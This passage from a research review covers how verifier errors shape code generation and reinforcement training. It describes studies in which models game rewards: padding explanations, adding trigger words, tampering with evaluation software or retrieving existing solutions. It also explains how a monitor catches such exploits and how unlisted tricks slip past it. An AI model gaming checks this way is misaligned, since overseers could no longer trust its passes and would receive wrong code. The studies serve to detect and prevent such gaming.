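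In experiments with four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer at a cost ratio of 4, even when computing was treated as free, but it varied widely at lower ratios. With more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Newer models solve most HumanEval tasks on the first attempt, but the argument still applies to any task that a model seldom gets right.

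Later work qualifies the limit but doesn't remove it. Iyengar proved that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with the same checker if it accepted no wrong programs, where N is the number of attempts and f is the fraction of wrong programs the checker accepts. Ten attempts with a checker that accepts one wrong program in a thousand lose at most one percentage point. The limit matters when the checker is lenient or there are many attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the loss from both how well the generator covers good answers and how the verifier trades off false acceptances against false rejections.

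A fixed rule such as "five attempts" is therefore hard to defend. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates and the spread of task difficulty from a small set of labelled examples, then chooses the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. SPLIT needs correctness labels for its examples, so it doesn't help someone who has no trustworthy tests for any task.

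All these calculations assume that f stays constant during the search. But a search that revises programs in response to the checker's scores can raise f, as happened in SpecBench when the search selected a stored table of answers over a real compiler. The problem is worse in training.

### When verifier errors only slow training

Rad and colleagues found that random errors only slow training as long as J is above zero. Their result follows from an equation for how the share of wrong programs for a task, w, changes during training:

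$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

The dot stands for the rate of change, η is the learning rate, and σ is the spread of the rewards for the task. The algorithm divides the rewards by σ. If J is positive, the right-hand side is negative whenever w is between 0 and 1, so w keeps shrinking towards zero, though more slowly when errors make J smaller. If w is 1, nothing changes, because the model never writes a correct program that training could reinforce.

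Experimental results have roughly matched this for moderate noise. Plesner and colleagues varied the rate of errors that applied to all the programs written for a task. Average validation scores stayed within one percentage point of those from training without errors at error rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, and Plesner and colleagues say the results do not establish a general tolerance for noise.

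### When errors misdirect it

A systematic error depends on what the model writes, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic because they could check every answer exactly, add known kinds of error to the reward and still track the true score.

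Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and then learned normally. Even a verifier that rejected every English answer only slowed them down. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating words. But if a verifier rejects every answer to one kind of task, the model has nothing to learn from on those tasks.

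Systematic false acceptances did lasting harm. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and progress stopped early. A verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models added the word and kept calculating. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote Python-like code, made up its output, and ended up with almost no correct answers.

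The outcome depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger. If answers with the trigger are at least as good as the others, rewarding them wastes the reward but does not undo what the model has learned. If they are worse than average and already common, training spreads the bad behaviour, but bad triggers that were rare at the start tended to disappear.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse. Youden's J did not predict them either. A verifier that accepts every correct answer has a t of 1, so its J cannot be negative, yet the "python" run collapsed. Rad and colleagues' equation does not cover this case because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted.

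Using an exact verifier at every tenth step turned most of the early stops into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Egashira and colleagues used small models and artificial triggers, and they left code generation to future work.

### Finding harmful errors before training

The errors to look for are those that put programs in the wrong order, since raising every score equally doesn't change which program is selected. Wahi (2026) also notes this in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) check for such errors before training by writing pairs of answers with known true scores and counting how often the verifier scores the worse one higher.

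The task was to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request, and a program could calculate exactly which features of the request were responsible. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an answer that cited every feature received a full score. This verifier scored the worse answer higher in 21% of pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were responsible. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

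Another verifier checked only the decision, not the reasons for it, so it did no better than chance at comparing explanations. It gave nearly every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps. Verifiers that mostly ranked answers in the right order did no harm. Repeat runs reproduced the direction of these effects but not their size.

Arunkumar and colleagues treat verifiers for code as exact, but the audits of hidden tests contradict this. Their check would still be useful for code if each pair consisted of a correct program and a slightly damaged copy. It might have flagged the verifier behind the training collapse that Shum and colleagues reported, because that verifier often scored failures above successes. However, the check can only find weaknesses that someone thought to include in the pairs.

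### Monitoring how the agent got its result

Coding agents can also get a false acceptance by looking things up or changing files. The Qwen Team at Alibaba reports this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) for a Qwen-Turbo model it trained on tasks built from GitHub pull requests, with tests as the reward. The team had already deleted later commits from the project histories and cut network access where a task did not need it.

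An automated review of the agent's runs found that most suspicious behaviour did not raise the pass rate. Runs that tampered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% of all runs. But runs that retrieved part of an existing solution passed 72% of the time. These were only 4.3% of runs, but training reinforces any behaviour that passes more often than average.

The team therefore added a monitor that records commands, network access, version-control operations and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs, and the team adds any new suspicious patterns to the list.

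The table gives averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. A pass counts as exploited if it triggered the monitor and clean otherwise.

| Training | Clean passes | Exploited passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| With the monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate, the sum of the other two columns, fell by almost eight points while clean passes rose by 20. The monitored model looks worse if judged by test results alone. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean passes fell sharply.

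These figures probably overstate the improvement, because training and evaluation used the same monitor. If a model learned a trick that isn't on the monitor's list, passes that used it would count as clean. Some runs that triggered the monitor may also have contained a genuine solution. A program can also pass cleanly and still be wrong if the tests miss the error. Running both models without network access and on more held-out tests would give a more independent measure.

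The Qwen Team found a similar problem when judges scored web pages from screenshots and source code. Models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not reward the extra length, and models trained with it scored higher on test tasks.

### Why training records are not enough

A monitor like this one works only because it adds information that the test results do not contain. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that such information is necessary. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let A be the share of answers it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is A(1 − q). If A rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to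 36%.

The training record contains the tasks, the answers, the verdicts and everything the algorithm calculates from them. It would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because the verdicts would not change. No method that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, or guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. More data from the same verifier doesn't help. The proof does not rule out a monitor built with prior knowledge of what cheating looks like, because that knowledge comes from outside the record.

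Moya and colleagues' remedy is to check some of the accepted answers for correctness. Training then adds a correction that makes the errors found this way less likely without affecting the growth in acceptance. They tested it on a small model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending.

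With ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The researchers had built the shortcut into the task and shown the model examples of it beforehand, so the audited errors were all much alike. Errors in real programs vary far more, and auditing a program requires reading it carefully against the specification or using a better set of tests.
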